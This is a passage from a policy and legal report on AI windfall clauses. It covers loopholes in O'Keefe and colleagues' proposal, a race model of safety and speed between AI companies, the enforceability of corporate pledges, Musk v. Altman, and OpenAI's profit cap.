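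Income can also end up in a related business that never signed the pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and add together the profits of all its subsidiaries worldwide. This would defeat the common tax strategy of leaving profits abroad. It would not fully cover businesses the parent only partly owns, or separate companies with the same shareholders. Large licence fees paid to a business outside the group's accounts would be a warning sign. To close the gap, the contract should cover every business under common control and count a proportionate share of the profits from minority stakes.

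A company might instead sell its most valuable AI to a buyer that had not signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain nothing unless the buyer paid more than the AI was worth to the seller. This is convincing if the buyer is unrelated to the seller, but shareholders who owned both companies would want the price to be as low as possible. An independent valuation would help, as would a rule that any buyer takes on the seller's promise.

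Owners can also become rich while the company reports little profit, because investors will pay today for profits they expect later. A company with a market value of $12 trillion would owe nothing in a year when it earned $100 billion, though its founders could sell shares or borrow against them. Anyone can spot this by comparing the company's market value with its payments. The remedy is to add a second trigger based on market value, with the payment made in shares.

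Finally, a company might gain power without much profit, for example by supplying its models to governments and hospitals at cost until these institutions could no longer manage without them. Outsiders could measure this by counting the essential services that depend on one company and estimating how long each would need to switch to another. A trigger based on revenue or market share would bring in some money, but no payment formula can correct the imbalance of power. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the clause distributes profits from AI, not control over it. They want everyone to have some say in how the distributor spends the money, perhaps by electing its managers, but they leave it to others to settle who should control advanced AI.

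### Doubts about the clause, and the comparison with tax

O'Keefe and colleagues write that they are not very confident that companies should adopt the clause. They accept that it may never take effect, and that companies with a real chance of earning a windfall may refuse to sign. The clause could weaken the incentive to innovate, and managers who feel they have already done good may behave worse in other ways. Signing might also look like a boast that the company will become colossal, which could attract hostile attention from politicians. And because the clause falls on companies rather than on wealthy individuals, workers or shareholders of modest means may bear some of the cost.

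Investors may also prefer rivals that have not signed a windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributor in shares and letting the company sell new shares with a prior claim on windfall profits. These new shares would help the company raise money but put their buyers ahead of the public. Without a limit on them, the company could promise most of the windfall to new investors before the distributor received anything.

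I think their most serious worry is about the rule of law. A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would be among the most powerful organizations in the world. It could hire the best lawyers, search the contract for loopholes, or bribe and threaten officials. Among other safeguards, they propose making the company pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court, but they do not claim these would be enough.

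In comparing the clause with taxation, they accept that decisions by democratic institutions often have a stronger claim to legitimacy, and that states may be better at making companies pay. Governments could still tax profits covered by the clause. An American company in the 20 percent bracket would also pay federal income tax at 21 percent, leaving it roughly 60 cents of each extra dollar.

To keep the combined burden reasonable, O'Keefe and colleagues would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause, and an independent body would decide whether a particular tax qualified. In a shorter paper, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest excusing companies once tax and clause payments together pass some threshold. Under either rule, a company might lobby for a mild tax to escape a more demanding promise. It would be safer to reduce the payment only by the extra tax the company had actually paid.

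They also argue that it is better to secure a promise early, since a company that already had its windfall could spend heavily to defeat a new tax. They recognize that this is in slight tension with their prediction that public anger over such profits would lead to harsh taxes, and answer that the fight would waste resources whichever side won.

### The Windfall Trust and later work

There is now an organization called the Windfall Trust. Anna Yelizarova, one of its founding researchers, presents an early version of its plan in *Windfall Trust*, a Foresight Institute talk. The trust would hold companies' windfall payments on behalf of all humanity and pay a basic income to the poorest people first, gradually raising the minimum that anyone lives on. The 2020 sketch instead gave everyone an equal claim. If the $250.8 billion went only to the poorest billion people, each would receive about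 $250 a year instead of $30.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes the aim as a worldwide safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues for a global dividend and for planning it now.

The organization has since taken on a broader role that includes advising governments, which is quite different from holding companies' money for the world's poor. The Windfall Trust calls itself a nonprofit that guides society through the economic transition to AI, and CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, a podcast from a Washington think tank, describes it as a "policy accelerator" that helps governments prepare. In *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, the trust warns that governments have no clear plan for a large economic disruption. Its atlas collects policies they might use, including worker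 retraining and universal basic capital, according to IFOW's *Windfall Policy Atlas*.

AI companies and their charities are interested in this work. OpenAI's *new policy ideas for the intelligence age* includes a Windfall Trust project on national working groups. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* lists "windfall or excess-returns mechanisms", higher taxes on capital and public wealth funds among the proposals worth studying and testing, but studying a windfall mechanism doesn't commit anyone to paying into one.

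The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* starts from the Windfall Clause and argues for giving people wide opportunities to benefit from AI from the outset, so that inequality is less likely to grow. Rawls objected to welfare-state capitalism on similar grounds. The Windfall Clause does nothing about ownership until a company is earning more than a thousandth of the world's output, and even then it may pay only in cash.

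## Judging whether companies would sign and keep a windfall clause

A payment formula matters only if companies agree to it and later pay. O'Keefe and colleagues think a company could gain by signing early, because the benefits start immediately and the promise costs little while a windfall is unlikely.

### What signing brings in and what it costs

Some of these benefits come from staff and customers. Researchers at Google and Microsoft have protested against uses of AI they considered unethical, so a company with a good reputation may find it easier to recruit. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than companies with a poor one. AI companies would probably save much less, because they compete for a small number of very well-paid people.

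A clause may also make governments less inclined to impose heavy taxes or seize the company. The mining company Union Minière tried something similar in the Belgian Congo after making huge profits from uranium for the first atomic bombs. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. The public is worse off if a modest clause takes the place of a larger tax.

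To estimate what the promise costs today, multiply the payment by its probability *p*, then discount it for the *t* years until it falls due at an annual rate *r*:

expected cost = *p* × payment ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

A company whose profit equals 2 percent of world output would owe $250.8 billion under the 2020 schedule. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of one such year, 20 years from now, and investors discount at 10 percent. The expected cost today is about $373 million. If the chance rises to 20 percent and that year is five years away, the expected cost is about $31 billion, more than 80 times as much.

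O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company with a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. They put the present cost at $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They discount future payments by multiplying by 0.9 for each year. The usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.08 billion, which a large technology company could still afford.

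Directors have duties to shareholders, so they should be less willing to sign a windfall clause as a windfall becomes more likely. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore treat a signature as some evidence that the company does not expect to pay.

### A race in which safety costs speed

There is another possible reason to sign, which is that a clause might make competition between AI companies less dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a pledge to this model. It has five main variables:

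- **Capability (*c*)** is how fast a team could build the AI if it took no precautions. It is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- **Safety (*s*)** runs from 0 to 1 and is the probability that the winner's AI does not cause a disaster.
- **Enmity (*e*)** is how much a team minds losing to a rival. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- **The pledged share (*τ*)** is the part of the prize that the winner gives away.
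- **Donation enmity (*d*)** is how much a team minds the prize going to the chosen causes. At 0 a donation is as good as winning and keeping the money, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe victory without a pledge is worth 1 to the winner. The expected payoffs depend on the winner's safety:

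| | Without a clause | With a clause |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | *s* | (1 − *τd*)*s* |
| Loser | (1 − *e*)*s* | (1 − *τd* − (1 − *τ*)*e*)*s* |
| Gap between winning and losing | *es* | (1 − *τ*)*es* |

The pledge shrinks the gap, so a team that is behind has less to gain from cutting corners to get ahead.

Suppose two companies have an enmity of 0.5 and know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the follower can catch up by choosing *s* − 0.2. That would earn it *s* − 0.2, against 0.5*s* if it accepted defeat. These payoffs are equal when *s* is 0.4. If the leader were any safer, the follower would gain by overtaking it, so the leader chooses 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

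Now suppose both companies have pledged half the prize to causes they like fairly well, with *d* at 0.2. The follower would get 0.9(*s* − 0.2) by drawing level and 0.65*s* by losing. These are equal when *s* is 0.72, so the chance of disaster falls to 28 percent. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to about 0.65 even though it gives away half the prize, and the follower's rises from 0.20 to about 0.47.

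### The three findings

Bova and colleagues first find that companies benefit from joining in a wide range of cases. In their typical race, with two companies, enmity of 0.5 and *μ* of 2, the average risk of disaster is about 23 percent and each company's average payoff is 0.58. If both pledge the whole prize, neither has a reason to race, the winner takes full precautions, and each company receives 1 − *d*. Both are therefore better off if *d* is below about 0.42.

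Bova and colleagues also find that companies have more reason to join when the competition is more dangerous. With five companies instead of two, their formulas give a 45 percent risk of disaster, and companies are better off joining for any *d* up to about 0.67. At that value, companies would join even though they would rather a rival kept the prize than have it go to the chosen causes. Bova and colleagues sensibly warn against making a race more dangerous to encourage signing.

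The third finding is that companies rarely want to withdraw once they learn each other's capabilities. Bova and colleagues show that if *d* is at most 0.5 and the leader is not already completely safe, there is always some clause that every company prefers to having none. But they concede the leader would want to weaken a strong clause signed earlier. In the example above, a leader that had pledged everything would prefer to pledge about 65 percent, just enough to make full safety worthwhile.

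But a company that prefers some clause to none may still want to drop the one it signed. In the typical two-company race, a leader that had pledged everything would do better with no clause about 72 percent of the time if *d* is 0.4, and 60 percent if *d* is 0.1. In most of these cases, its lead is so large that it would take full precautions even without the clause. Its withdrawal in those cases would not make the race more dangerous, but the intended recipients would lose the money.

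### What the results depend on

The results depend on four assumptions: every rival signs, there is a single winner, the winner pays, and nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster. A company that could get rich from safe, ordinary products would gain no safety from the clause and would lose money.

The size of the pledge matters too. At a profit of 2 percent of world output, the 2020 schedule gives a *τ* of only about 0.105. With *d* at 0.2, that lowers the average risk of disaster in the typical race from 23 percent to 21 percent. A clause designed to share money would therefore do little to slow a race unless it took a much larger share of the prize.

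Recent work gives mixed support to the idea that competition makes companies cut corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a two-player race in which unsafe moves earned more and brought faster progress, but made a setback more likely for a player who won or tied. Players who fell behind tended to act less safely, much like the follower in the model. But the setback affected only the player who took the risk, while a disaster in the model affects everyone.

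*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) suggests the opposite. In its model, businesses that use AI bear some of the costs of unsafe systems, so they will pay more for safer ones, and competition among these businesses generally raises spending on safety. That seems plausible for faults that customers notice, such as a chatbot giving wrong answers, but less so for a rare disaster whose costs fall mostly on people who never bought the product.

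*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, the harm that one company's risks impose on others, and the contest itself. A windfall clause mainly affects the contest. An impatient company would want to move quickly even if it had no rivals.

### Rivals who refuse to sign

Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only once all competitors have joined, so that no company is bound alone. But this lets any one company block the arrangement. The list of competitors would have to include serious developers in other countries, and perhaps governments, which Bova and colleagues leave to later research.

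The model might also not apply to rivals who dislike each other too much. Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Such a team has no reason to slow down to make the race safer when it may lose.

### Who picks the causes

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (Larks, 2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a clause could make the race worse by giving chief executives a vast fund to direct. Ben West illustrated this with an example in the discussion under the post. A chief executive who owns 10 percent of a company normally gets 10 percent of its profits. If the company pledges half its profits, the executive gets 5 percent personally and decides which causes receive another 50 percent. Someone with strong political views might well prefer that.

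The clause would also make losing worse for rival executives. They probably own some of the winner's shares through index funds, so they would normally get a little of its profit. With the clause, much of that profit would instead go to causes the winner favours.

The race model can represent this argument if the winner and loser value the donations differently. The gap between winning and losing is then [(1 − *τ*)*e* + *τ*(*d*₂ − *d*₁)]*s*, where *s* is the winner's safety, *d*₁ is the winner's donation enmity and *d*₂ is the loser's. Suppose the winner picks the causes, so *d*₁ is 0, and the loser objects to them as much as to the winner keeping the money, so *d*₂ is 0.5. With half the prize pledged (*τ* = 0.5) and enmity *e* of 0.5, the gap is 0.5*s*, the same as without a clause. If the loser objects to the causes more, so *d*₂ is 0.8, the gap grows to 0.65*s* and the clause makes the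 race more dangerous.

West replied that the 2020 proposal would send the money to a trust outside the company's control, so the chief executive would not be the one spending it. Larks answered that no company had set up such a trust, and that managers would have a lot of influence over its design if one did. Another commenter, Misha Yagudin, asked whether board supervision would help. Larks thought a board would stop an executive from buying yachts but would rarely overrule a choice between charities, especially at start-ups whose founders control the votes.

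West is right about the proposal, but companies' actions since then fit Larks's fear better. Anthropic still owns its share fund, and its founders will choose their own causes. Larks suggests that all companies name the same beneficiaries in advance, for example by promising equal cash payments to everyone. If they did, no executive would gain a political fund by winning, and the clause could reduce the incentive to race, as Bova and colleagues describe.

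### Winners who want power

Naming the beneficiaries does not help if companies are racing for something they can't give away. Bova and colleagues allow the prize to include market share or economic power, but they assume the winner can divide it. Suppose half of what a company wants is money and the other half is control over how AI develops. Pledging every dollar would shrink the gap between winning and losing by only half. A company that cared only about control would race just as hard with or without the pledge.

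### Keeping the promise after winning

The model's third finding concerns companies that are still racing. But once a company has won safely, it no longer needs its rivals to hold back, so paying brings it little except goodwill.

Cullen O'Keefe, posting as Cullen (2022), published a critique by the AI safety researcher Jan Leike in a post titled *Jan Leike*. Leike imagines a company with $11 trillion in annual profits and argues that it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees in a single year to escape the clause. Even if the drafters had spent $10 million on the contract, the company could outspend them a million to one. Leike compares this with McDonald's libel case against two activists, in which McDonald's outspent them by less than a thousand to one. Under the 2020 schedule, the company would owe about $2 trillion at today's world output, so it would have less reason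 to fight than Leike supposes, but still a very strong one.

One reply to Leike was that legal spending has diminishing returns, since even the best lawyers can't change the facts or choose the judge. Paolo Bova suggested that wealthy governments might help defend the clause, but admitted they might have other priorities. O'Keefe was not persuaded by Leike's critique and recommended naming one or a few recipients, each with a strong reason to sue. These are good reasons to think a company might lose in court, but they depend on enforcement rather than the company's willingness to pay.

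### Whether anyone has signed

No major AI company committed to a windfall clause in the first years after the proposal. In *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, AABoyles (2020) asked forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus whether one would by January 2025. The question resolved to "No", and the forecasters had put the chance of a commitment at 1 percent.

OpenAI has since dropped its profit cap, which was the closest thing to a windfall clause. Newer pledges, such as Anthropic's share fund, have taken other forms.

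This record counts against the claim that goodwill and easier recruitment are enough to make a single company sign, especially since the early years were the cheapest time to do it. It does not refute the race model, which predicts that companies will join together, not that one will go first. Cost alone is unlikely to explain the refusals, since the shares in Anthropic's fund are worth over 100 times O'Keefe and colleagues' estimate of what an early promise would cost. Companies may be more reluctant to accept a fixed formula and an outside recipient than to set aside a large sum that they still control.

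## Finding out who can enforce a pledge

A company that signs a pledge may still break it, and what happens then depends mostly on the promise's legal form. To find out whether anyone could enforce a pledge, get hold of the document behind the announcement and answer five questions in order:

1. What legal form does the promise take?
2. Who has standing to sue over it?
3. Who can amend or cancel it, and does anyone else have to agree?
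4. What could a court order if the company broke it?
5. Could the company escape that order, or delay it until it no longer mattered?

If there is no document behind the announcement, the exercise usually ends at the second question.

### Six legal forms

A **public statement**, such as a press release or a blog post, rarely binds anyone. American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return (consideration) or reasonably acted on the promise (reliance). The giving pledges of Anthropic's founders, which the company describes as revocable, probably fall into this group.

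A **charitable pledge** is a promise to give to a particular charity. Consideration might be the charity's promise to name a building after the donor, and reliance might be starting to build it. In a 1989 Massachusetts case, a dying man promised his synagogue $25,000 in front of witnesses, and the synagogue put the money in its budget for a library. The court refused to make his estate pay, because a line in a budget was not enough reliance. A few states enforce charitable pledges without consideration or reliance. But a promise to benefit "humanity" names no charity that could sue to enforce it.

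A **contract with a named beneficiary** is stronger because the beneficiary can sue even if it did not sign, as long as the contract was meant to benefit it. But the signers can usually agree to change the terms until the beneficiary relies on them or sues.

A company can also put the promise in its **corporate charter**, the founding document it files with the state. In Delaware, the board and shareholders with a majority of the votes can normally amend a charter. The company can make this harder by giving the recipient a special share whose holder must approve any change to the promise.

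In a **public benefit corporation**, only stockholders can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose. Under Delaware law, they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, which a small investment fund could afford. OpenAI was still private in May 2026, so the 2 percent threshold applied. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) put the company's valuation at $852 billion, which made the threshold about $17 billion. Stockholders who own enough to sue also have an obvious reason not to demand that the company give more away.

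Under a **charitable trust**, the state attorney general can sue to enforce the pledge, and some other people may be able to as well. The trustees can't change the trust's purpose merely because they prefer another.

The table summarizes the usual rules, which vary by state. The time limits are from California and Delaware, the two states that matter most for American AI companies.

| Legal form | Who has standing | Who can amend it | What a court can order | Time limit |
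|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Usually nobody | The company alone | Nothing on the promise itself, but damages for fraud if someone proves it | California: three years from discovery for fraud |
| Charitable pledge | The charity, if it gave consideration or relied on the promise | The donor alone until then, and afterwards only with the charity's consent | Payment, or sometimes only what the charity lost by relying | California: four years if written, two if oral |
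| Contract with a named beneficiary | The parties and the beneficiary | The parties together, and the beneficiary too once it has relied or sued | Damages, or delivery of the promised shares | California: four years if written. Delaware: three, or up to 20 if the contract allows |
| Corporate charter term | Stockholders | The board and a majority of votes, unless the charter asks for more | Compliance with the charter | Delaware: usually three years |
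| Public benefit corporation duty | Stockholders above the ownership threshold | The board and a majority of votes | A halt to a decision, but rarely damages | Delaware: usually three years |
| Charitable trust | The attorney general, trustees and people with a special interest, including donors in some states | A court, if the purpose becomes impossible or impractical | Return of assets, removal of trustees, or a halt to a transaction | California: three years for a donor, ten for the attorney general |

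### How much directors may give away

A promise is also open to challenge if the directors had no power to make it. Delaware lets every corporation donate "for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes". Its courts also apply the business judgment rule, so they do not second-guess informed directors who act in good faith and have no personal stake in a decision. Without this rule, directors would avoid risks that are good for shareholders on average.

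The permission has two main limits. The first is that a gift must be reasonable in size. As a loose guide, judges use the limit on tax deductions for corporate charity, which O'Keefe and colleagues give as 10 percent of a year's taxable income. In the one Delaware case the researchers found on the point, the parties disagreed over whether a gift to a museum was 7 percent of the company's net income or more than 15 percent, and the court approved the gift without deciding which figure was right. The researchers found no modern American case in which a court had struck down a corporate gift.

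The second limit is conflict of interest. A manager who also draws a salary from the charity would probably lose the rule's protection. Sitting on the charity's board has not been enough to lose it, and courts have let managers direct company money to charities they like.

A windfall clause could require far more than 10 percent of income. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been an absurd salary for a company of that size, but nobody could have known in 2005 that the options would bring him so much.

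This is a good argument for a promise made early, but it does not help a company that is already enormously valuable and gives away shares at once. A gift of $74 billion, the value of Anthropic's share fund, would fall within the 10 percent guide only if the company's taxable income were at least $740 billion. Its directors would probably have to rely on the company's public purpose or on stockholders' approval instead. The business judgment rule protects directors who choose to give, but it equally protects those who decide, for business reasons, not to give, and it gives nobody a right to demand the gift.

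### Musk v. Altman

The largest test so far of a charitable-trust claim against an AI company came from Elon Musk, who cofounded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. Musk sued in August 2024. He said he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and be open source, meaning it would publish its technology for anyone to use. He alleged that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two other founders, broke both conditions by moving OpenAI's staff and intellectual property into a for-profit company.

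Some of the evidence was awkward for OpenAI. In September 2017, Musk threatened to stop funding the organization unless the others committed to the nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Two months later, Brockman wrote in his private notes that if they became a for-profit within three months of saying they were committed, "then it was a lie". Both passages appear in the judge's January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw).

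OpenAI also had evidence. Musk himself had suggested attaching it to his car company, Tesla, and Altman had sent him the terms of the planned for-profit at the end of August 2018, just over six months before OpenAI announced it.

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring because the central question, whether a charitable trust existed, was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But Fortune (2025) reported that she also strongly indicated she would be inclined to block the conversion if a trust did exist.

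A charitable trust needs a donor who intends to create one, some property and a charitable purpose. The parties fought hardest over the purpose. A gift to a hospital creates a trust if it is for medical research, but not if it is for the hospital's general use. OpenAI argued that Musk had given it money for its general work. The judge thought a trial should settle whether Musk had attached conditions, and held that conditions could establish a charitable purpose even if they matched what OpenAI already meant to do.

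She also let Musk sue as a donor, which not every court would have done. Under an influential 1959 summary of American trust law, donors can't enforce a charitable trust unless they have a special interest in it, but under the 2012 version they can. California courts had been moving the same way. In 2005, one let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, which had accepted money for a professorship in heart and chest surgery and then failed to appoint a qualified person. Musk had sent much of his money through donor-advised funds, which are accounts that a charity owns and the donor only advises on, but the judge held that he still had standing.

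This part of the ruling is encouraging for donors who attach clear conditions to their gifts, but it doesn't help the far larger group of people who never gave a company anything but whom it has promised to benefit.

Standing also affects what a person can ask for. In January 2026, Musk wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to pay him personally more than $100 billion. His expert had multiplied the value of the business by the nonprofit's share of it, then by the portion of that share he attributed to Musk's donations. In April, less than three weeks before the trial, Musk asked instead for the court to return the gains to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, undo the October 2025 recapitalization, and supervise OpenAI's future conduct.

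OpenAI (2026) objected that Musk was now suing on behalf of the nonprofit, which the judge had already ruled he could not do. It added that in California only a director, enough of its members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a nonprofit's director, and that Musk was none of these. OpenAI had a stake in the outcome, but its objection shows a real difficulty for donors, who look self-interested if they ask for their money back and may have no right to ask that it go to the charity instead.

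Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki. That left claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI commit the breach. The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026, and lasted three weeks. The nine jurors advised the judge, who had the final decision.

On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that they did not get past the first question on the verdict form. The American Bazaar gives the cut-off dates as August 5, 2021 for the first claim, August 5, 2022 for the second and November 14, 2021 for the third. A claim was too late if the harm came before its cut-off date and Musk knew or should have known about it.

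On timing, OpenAI argued that it had set up the for-profit in 2019, after Musk's direct donations had stopped. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment was announced in January 2023.

Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims from the bench, saying "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the verdict. She told the parties a brief written ruling would follow, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

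Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's donations had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or what a court could have done about a breach. The judge had started hearing evidence on remedies, and Musk's expert had spent an hour explaining a figure of $134 billion, when the verdict arrived. The case is therefore not a finding that OpenAI kept its promises. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the decision "substantive", which is fair in the sense that a missed deadline is a complete defence.

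Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judge suggested that this would be difficult, because when the time limit ran out is a question of fact, and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The unusual use of an advisory jury could complicate the appeal. A law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) says that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, so the judge's own findings matter more. The trial did not cover Musk's antitrust claims and some others, and on July 1 the judge appointed a mediator for them (MLex, *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI*, 2026).

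Companies often move away from a promise in small steps, and each step may look too minor to justify a lawsuit until the deadline to sue has passed. A contract can reduce this danger by requiring the company to certify every year that it is keeping the promise, so that a false certificate gives the recipient a new claim. Public officials also have more time to sue. Under California's ten-year limit, the attorney general could sue until March 2029 over a breach in March 2019, though in this case the attorney general had already agreed, on conditions, not to oppose the recapitalization.

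### The remedies problem

Even if someone has standing, sues in time and proves that the company broke its promise, the court may be unable to remedy the breach. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a law student describes this problem in English law and suspects that it exists in other countries with similar legal systems, including the United States.

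The usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, which should leave the injured party as well off as if the other side had performed. When the injured party has lost a chance of future money, an English court estimates how likely the money was, and awards nothing if the chance was merely speculative. If an AI company broke a windfall clause two years before its profits surged, the recipient would have to persuade a judge that the company was about to earn more than 1 percent of the world's output, and most of the evidence would be in the company's own files. Will Greenman, commenting on an earlier post in the same series, doubted that a court would believe this of a single business unit.

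The alternative is specific performance, an order to do what the contract requires. Courts grant it when money would not be an adequate substitute, for example when someone has promised to sell a particular house. A promise to pay cash seldom qualifies. English courts also refuse the order if the recipient gave nothing in return, or if it would force the company to break a contract with an innocent third party. So a company could sell its most promising technology to a buyer that knew nothing of the clause, and the recipient could then only claim damages.

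According to the essay, a rational company would usually prefer to break the clause, a choice lawyers call efficient breach. If the company from the earlier example, which owes $250.8 billion, thinks the recipient has a 60 percent chance of winning in court, its expected payment is about $150 billion. It could therefore spend up to $100 billion on litigation and still come out ahead. Even if it were certain to lose, delaying payment for five years without interest would reduce the debt to about $156 billion in today's money, at a 10 percent discount rate.

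The argument is strongest when the company breaks the clause before any windfall. But once the company has reported the profit, the formula gives an exact sum, so a court doesn't have to guess at probabilities. It can treat the sum as an ordinary debt, add interest and, if necessary, seize bank accounts or other property. Large companies pay judgments they dislike because refusing would frighten their lenders and customers. Collecting is harder when the company has moved its valuable assets elsewhere, or when a government depends on it so heavily that officials hesitate to enforce a judgment against it.

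### Proposed answers

Drafting can address some of these problems. The recipient can give something in return, such as research or advice, so that the contract is not a pure gift. The contract can name specific performance as the main remedy, though a judge need not order it. It can also send disputes about the size of the loss to a panel of experts, whose decisions English courts rarely overturn. The company would want sceptics about AI on the panel, which could push awards down.

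A bolder clause would have both sides accept from the outset that a windfall is a realistic possibility, so that the company can't later call it speculation. According to the essay itself, a court would more likely than not strike this out as a penalty, because the company could owe billions for breaking a contract under which the recipient would probably have received nothing. Greenman suggests fixing the damages in advance, but very large fixed sums would face the same objection.

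**Escrowed shares** look more promising. The company issues the shares at the start and hands them to a neutral agent, who releases them to the recipient when the trigger is met. The recipient does not need a court to find the money, and a court is more willing to order delivery of shares that nobody can buy elsewhere. The company could still dispute whether the trigger had been met, so an outside auditor should decide that. It could also dilute the holding. If it increased the total number of shares by a quarter, a 5 percent stake would shrink to 4 percent. The agreement needs rules for topping up the stake and for who votes the shares before release.

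**Early transfer** goes further and gives the recipient the shares outright, so there is no promise left to break. But the giver must choose now, before anyone knows which company will do well or what people will need. The shares could be worthless by the time another company earns a windfall from AI. Several companies could spread this risk by each transferring a small stake to the same trust.

A pledge is safer with several enforcers than with one. An attorney general has many other cases and answers to voters, and a charity that hopes for more money from the company may not want to sue it. In 1964, California's highest court allowed people other than the attorney general to enforce charitable trusts, partly because one office could not watch every charity. It also wanted to protect charities from harassment by the general public. A sensible contract would therefore give standing to a short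 list of recipients with different interests, rather than to everyone, and pay those recipients' legal costs.

**A statute**, unlike a contract, can give citizens standing to sue, set a longer time limit for claims, fix the interest on late payments and bind any buyer of the company's technology. The company can't amend it alone, but it can lobby for repeal, and a US law would be hard to enforce against a business that had moved abroad. A statute is the best remedy against a company that would outlast a private opponent in court, but it depends on a government willing to act.

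### One promise in three forms

Imagine that an AI company promises that in two years it will give 5 percent of its shares to a fund for medical care in poor countries. When the date arrives, the stake is worth $50 billion, and a new board decides to keep it. Over the next three years, the share price triples.

If the promise was only a press release, the fund will almost certainly get nothing. The fund gave nothing in return, and it would struggle to show that it reasonably relied on the promise unless it had, say, started building clinics with the company's encouragement. Investors who bought shares because of the promise might sue for fraud, but any damages would go to them, not to patients.

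If the company signed a **contract** with the fund, and the fund promised something in return, the fund can sue. English courts generally value a loss at the date of the breach, and American courts often do the same, so damages would be about $50 billion plus interest. An order to deliver the shares would instead give the fund shares worth $150 billion. A company that expects its shares to rise quickly therefore has an incentive to argue for damages and delay the case. The fund's managers might also settle for much less, particularly if they owe their jobs to the company.

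If the company made a **completed transfer to an independent trustee** on the day of the announcement, the new board has nothing to withhold because the trustee already owns the shares. The trustee must use them for medical care, and the attorney general can step in if it does not. The company would have to prove a defect in the original gift to get the shares back. The trustee's independence needs checking, since a trustee whom the company can dismiss may be slow to oppose it. The trustee's 5 percent stake also gives it a stockholder's rights. If the company is a public benefit corporation, that stake exceeds the 2 percent needed to sue directors who ignored the company's public purpose.

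## Following OpenAI's profit cap through restructuring

In 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the cap in exchange for about a quarter of the company's shares and a right to more. It had not yet collected anything under the cap. Whether the public gained or lost depends mainly on how large OpenAI becomes and on a figure the company has never published.

### What OpenAI promised

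OpenAI described its aims in broad terms before it attached numbers to them. In its 2016 and 2017 tax filings, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, it wrote that it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". In its 2018 Charter, it committed to spreading benefits broadly and avoiding undue concentration of power, and wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own.

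The Charter does not promise anyone money, since "broadly distributed benefits" could equally mean a dividend or cheap access to a chatbot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, leaned towards access in a May 2025 letter to employees, published by OpenAI (2025), writing that offering a service that does so much for so many people was one of the most direct ways to fulfil the mission.

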